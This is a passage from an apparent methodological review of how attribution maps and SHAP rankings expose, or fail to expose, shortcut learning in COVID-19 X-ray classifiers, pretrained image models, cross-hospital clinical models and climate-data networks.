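The link between source and label was even stronger in early COVID-19 research, where many teams took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second, and networks trained on the second also did well on their own test images but poorly on the first.

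The researchers looked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and the original networks still had it when the Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then computed attribution maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images instead of using the watermark study's single black reference. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image, where the patient's position shows.

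DeGrave and colleagues checked these suspicions by editing images. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds as much as the marker swap did, and four raised the negative image's log-odds by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised its log-odds by 6.57.

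These edits measure reliance directly. They also separate the claim about markers from the fall in performance, which could have had several causes.

The study also found shortcuts that an external test would not reveal. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and positive and negative images differed in positioning in the same way. A model that uses such a feature can pass an external test because both datasets share the confounder.

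### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Many medical classifiers now start from a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined networks that had learned their representations without task labels. One was PubMedCLIP, trained on medical images and their captions. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of images from two sources. The NIH images were all negative. The others, which included both positive and negative cases, came from the public collection that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positives.

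The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the other collection was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images there. The 40% figure is based on only 25 test images, so it could easily be off by 20 points.

To see what PubMedCLIP used, they explained the similarity between two images. If Φ(x) is the representation of image x, the similarity and its explanation are

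$$y=\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle,\qquad \mathrm{BiLRP}(y)=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The method runs LRP on each number in the two representations, then multiplies the pixel scores of one image by those of the other to show which pairs of regions make the images similar. In two pairs of COVID-19 images, these regions were text annotations that appeared in both images. The computation requires neither a diagnosis nor the source of an image. But two pairs are a small sample, and the 40% error rate doesn't confirm that the text caused the errors.

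The evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs. The maps showed that CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. They also showed that SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered crops of the same picture, matched photographs of fish by the people in them. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested classifiers on data in which the logo or the people no longer predicted the class.

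| Classes and model | Accuracy on original data (%) | Accuracy without the link (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| Trucks, CLIP without its most text-sensitive parts | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Trucks, supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| Fish, SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Fish, Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Fish, supervised network | 86.2 | 84.2 |

For CLIP, the map suggested a feature. Adding the logo to every image lowered accuracy, and removing the parts of the network that respond to text restored it. An incorrect map would probably not have led to a repair that worked.

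Their study of factory inspection comes closest to testing a global attribution. A simple detector flagged defective products by comparing each image, pixel by pixel, with images of defect-free ones. The researchers divided the detector's score among spatial frequencies and averaged the results over all defective test images. Much of the score came from high frequencies, which represent very fine detail, including detail in the background.

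They then switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which removes some of that detail. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. With a blur added at the input, F1 was 0.94 before the switch and 0.93 after. The switch lowered the anomaly score of every image, so a new decision threshold might also have recovered some of the loss.

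### SHAP rankings at different hospitals

Tabular data suit the two-environment comparison better than images, because a column such as blood sodium means the same thing at every hospital. The bike-sharing and wine comparisons used groups within public datasets, whereas several medical studies have data from separate institutions.

In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees at one site, applied them unchanged at six others and compared the results with models refitted at each site, according to the survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*. They also examined how the SHAP effects of the ten leading features varied between sites. Where the transported model lost accuracy, feature importance generally differed markedly too. With only six external sites,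 this association can't show which feature caused a loss, or whether that feature's link to the label had changed or only its distribution.

Other studies treat agreement between rankings as reassuring. *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) reports that the mean absolute SHAP values of 17 features had a rank correlation of 0.865 between two patient cohorts. That sounds like close agreement, but it leaves room for the very change that the two-environment test looks for. If the top feature falls to eleventh place and the ten features below it each move up one, the rank correlation is

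$$1-\frac{6\,(10^2+10\cdot 1^2)}{17\,(17^2-1)}=0.865$$

The same overall correlation could occur even if a spurious feature dropped from first place to below the middle of the list, so each feature's rank in the two cohorts is more informative than the correlation.

With very few features, rank correlation has the opposite problem. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares SHAP rankings between two human cell lines, and between two days in one of those lines. The order stayed the same between cell lines but was less consistent between days. The model had only two features, both measures of the same gene activity, so two unrelated rankings would agree half the time by chance.

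A stable ranking sometimes supports no conclusion about the label. *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* reports that baseline mouth opening remained the top feature by mean absolute SHAP, with the same direction of effect, in 639 patients at external clinics. The researchers took this as a strong sign that the predictor generalises. If they kept the model fixed, we would expect both results whether or not mouth opening still predicted the outcome, as with s in the worked example. If they refitted the model at the new clinics, the stable direction would be evidence against a reversal of its link to the outcome.

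*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* has the same problem. It applies SHAP to external cohorts to check whether the model's reasoning transferred, but only a fixed model's accuracy can fail to transfer, and SHAP doesn't measure accuracy.

A change in ranking can be equally ambiguous. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* reports that a model comparing these two kinds of breathing support had different leading SHAP features at two Californian hospitals. Severity of illness and the circumstances of care ranked highest at one, and laboratory values ranked highest at the other. The rankings could differ only because the features are distributed differently at the two hospitals, even if every feature had the same effect at both. Nobody can check these rankings against the truth for individual patients,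 because each patient receives one treatment and the outcome under the other is unknown.

Comparing separately trained models comes closer to detecting a changed link. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses this approach as a baseline. It fits one model to each source, computes Shapley values and ranks features by the largest absolute differences between the models. When the link flips, the result depends on which values are compared. In the worked example, retraining gives s the same mean absolute SHAP in A and the flipped B, but the signed values for the same case differ by 4.39.

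### Correlated inputs in climate data

Refitting models brings back the instability that correlated features cause. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) measured this instability under known changes in correlation in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. They generated sea surface temperature maps whose 460 grid cells were correlated as in real records, then strengthened those correlations in steps. The label was a sum of one function per cell, so the correct attribution could be calculated from the formula.

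The researchers trained ten networks for each of nine correlation levels and four training-set sizes, 360 in all, and compared their SHAP maps with the correct ones. Stronger correlation didn't reduce average agreement, but it made agreement much more variable when training data were limited, so some maps were close to the correct ones and others were far from them. With a million training examples, agreement was nearly perfect at every correlation level.

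Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions and that SHAP described each of them fairly accurately. Part of their evidence is that the SHAP value for each block of cells matched the sum of the values for its individual cells. But the two are equal by definition for a model that adds up one function per cell, so we would expect the match from any network that had learned the label's formula well. Their other checks, which perturbed cells and measured the change in output, also gave no sign that correlation made the attributions less accurate.

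The experiment changed the correlations between inputs, not one feature's link to the label, so it doesn't test whether SHAP would rank a spurious feature lower. But it is relevant to comparisons between hospitals, because models refitted once at each hospital could rank two correlated laboratory values differently by chance. Krell and colleagues found that maps on which the ten networks agreed were usually closer to the truth, and that scoring two-by-two blocks of cells improved agreement considerably. The equivalent for hospital data would be to train several models per hospital and score related measurements as a group.

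### When the map looks right

DeGrave and colleagues' maps exposed a problem partly because a marker appears at a specific place in the image, where a doctor can see that it is irrelevant. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, by Bassi and Attux, also studied COVID-19 X-rays. They used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the image. Their LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists had also marked as potentially important. Yet the model performed differently on internal and external data, which revealed a bias in the dataset.

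The two findings are compatible because a map shows which area of an image a network uses, but not which property of that area. If positive and negative images differ in contrast, a network can classify them by the contrast within the lungs, and its map will look medically sensible. Outlining the lungs first makes a sensible-looking map even more likely.

The link between an image property and the label can differ between real datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to recognise specific image properties, then checked whether those networks could separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. Networks trained to recognise sharpness or contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method needs no attribution, but it shows only that a shortcut is available,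 not that a given model uses it.

Zech and colleagues also found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from those of its inpatient wards without error. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8%) than in the inpatient wards (41.1%). The emergency department's scanner stored images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images by hand.

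### Several differences at once

An experimenter who plants a feature can change its link to the label and nothing else, but hospitals differ in several ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than those at NIH, and most of its images came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to move. Its images were also labelled as pneumonia if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a more liberal standard than at the other hospitals. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop in AUROC from 0.750 to 0.695 when a network trained at NIH was tested at Mount Sinai.

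A model's true reliance on a feature is also unknown unless someone measures it. Swapping markers and adding logos worked because those features can be cut out and moved. A patient's age or a hospital's admission policy can't be edited this way because it may affect the whole image. For tabular models, changing one column is easy, but none of the SHAP comparisons above both measures reliance this way and checks how the column's link to the label differed between hospitals.

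### Which cases get published

Published examples show that attribution can expose a natural shortcut, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. A map that highlights a hospital marker makes a memorable figure. If the map instead highlights the lungs while the model uses image contrast, it looks like a success, and nobody learns otherwise unless someone tests the model elsewhere. The published examples could therefore consist almost entirely of successes even if attribution exposed only one natural shortcut in five.

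The successes are also less independent than they appear. Researchers already suspected text on X-rays after 2018, and DeGrave and colleagues cite that earlier work when they report their own maps. Kauffmann and colleagues note that an earlier study had found that supervised models used the garbage-truck logo. DeGrave and colleagues also describe the drop in external performance before the maps, so they were already looking for a fault.

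That order fits the advice of Adebayo and colleagues to confirm reliance on a suspected visible artefact by computing attributions on images that contain it, for the class it accompanies. In most of these cases, the suspicion came from a test on new data, knowledge of how the dataset was assembled or earlier reports of the same artefact.
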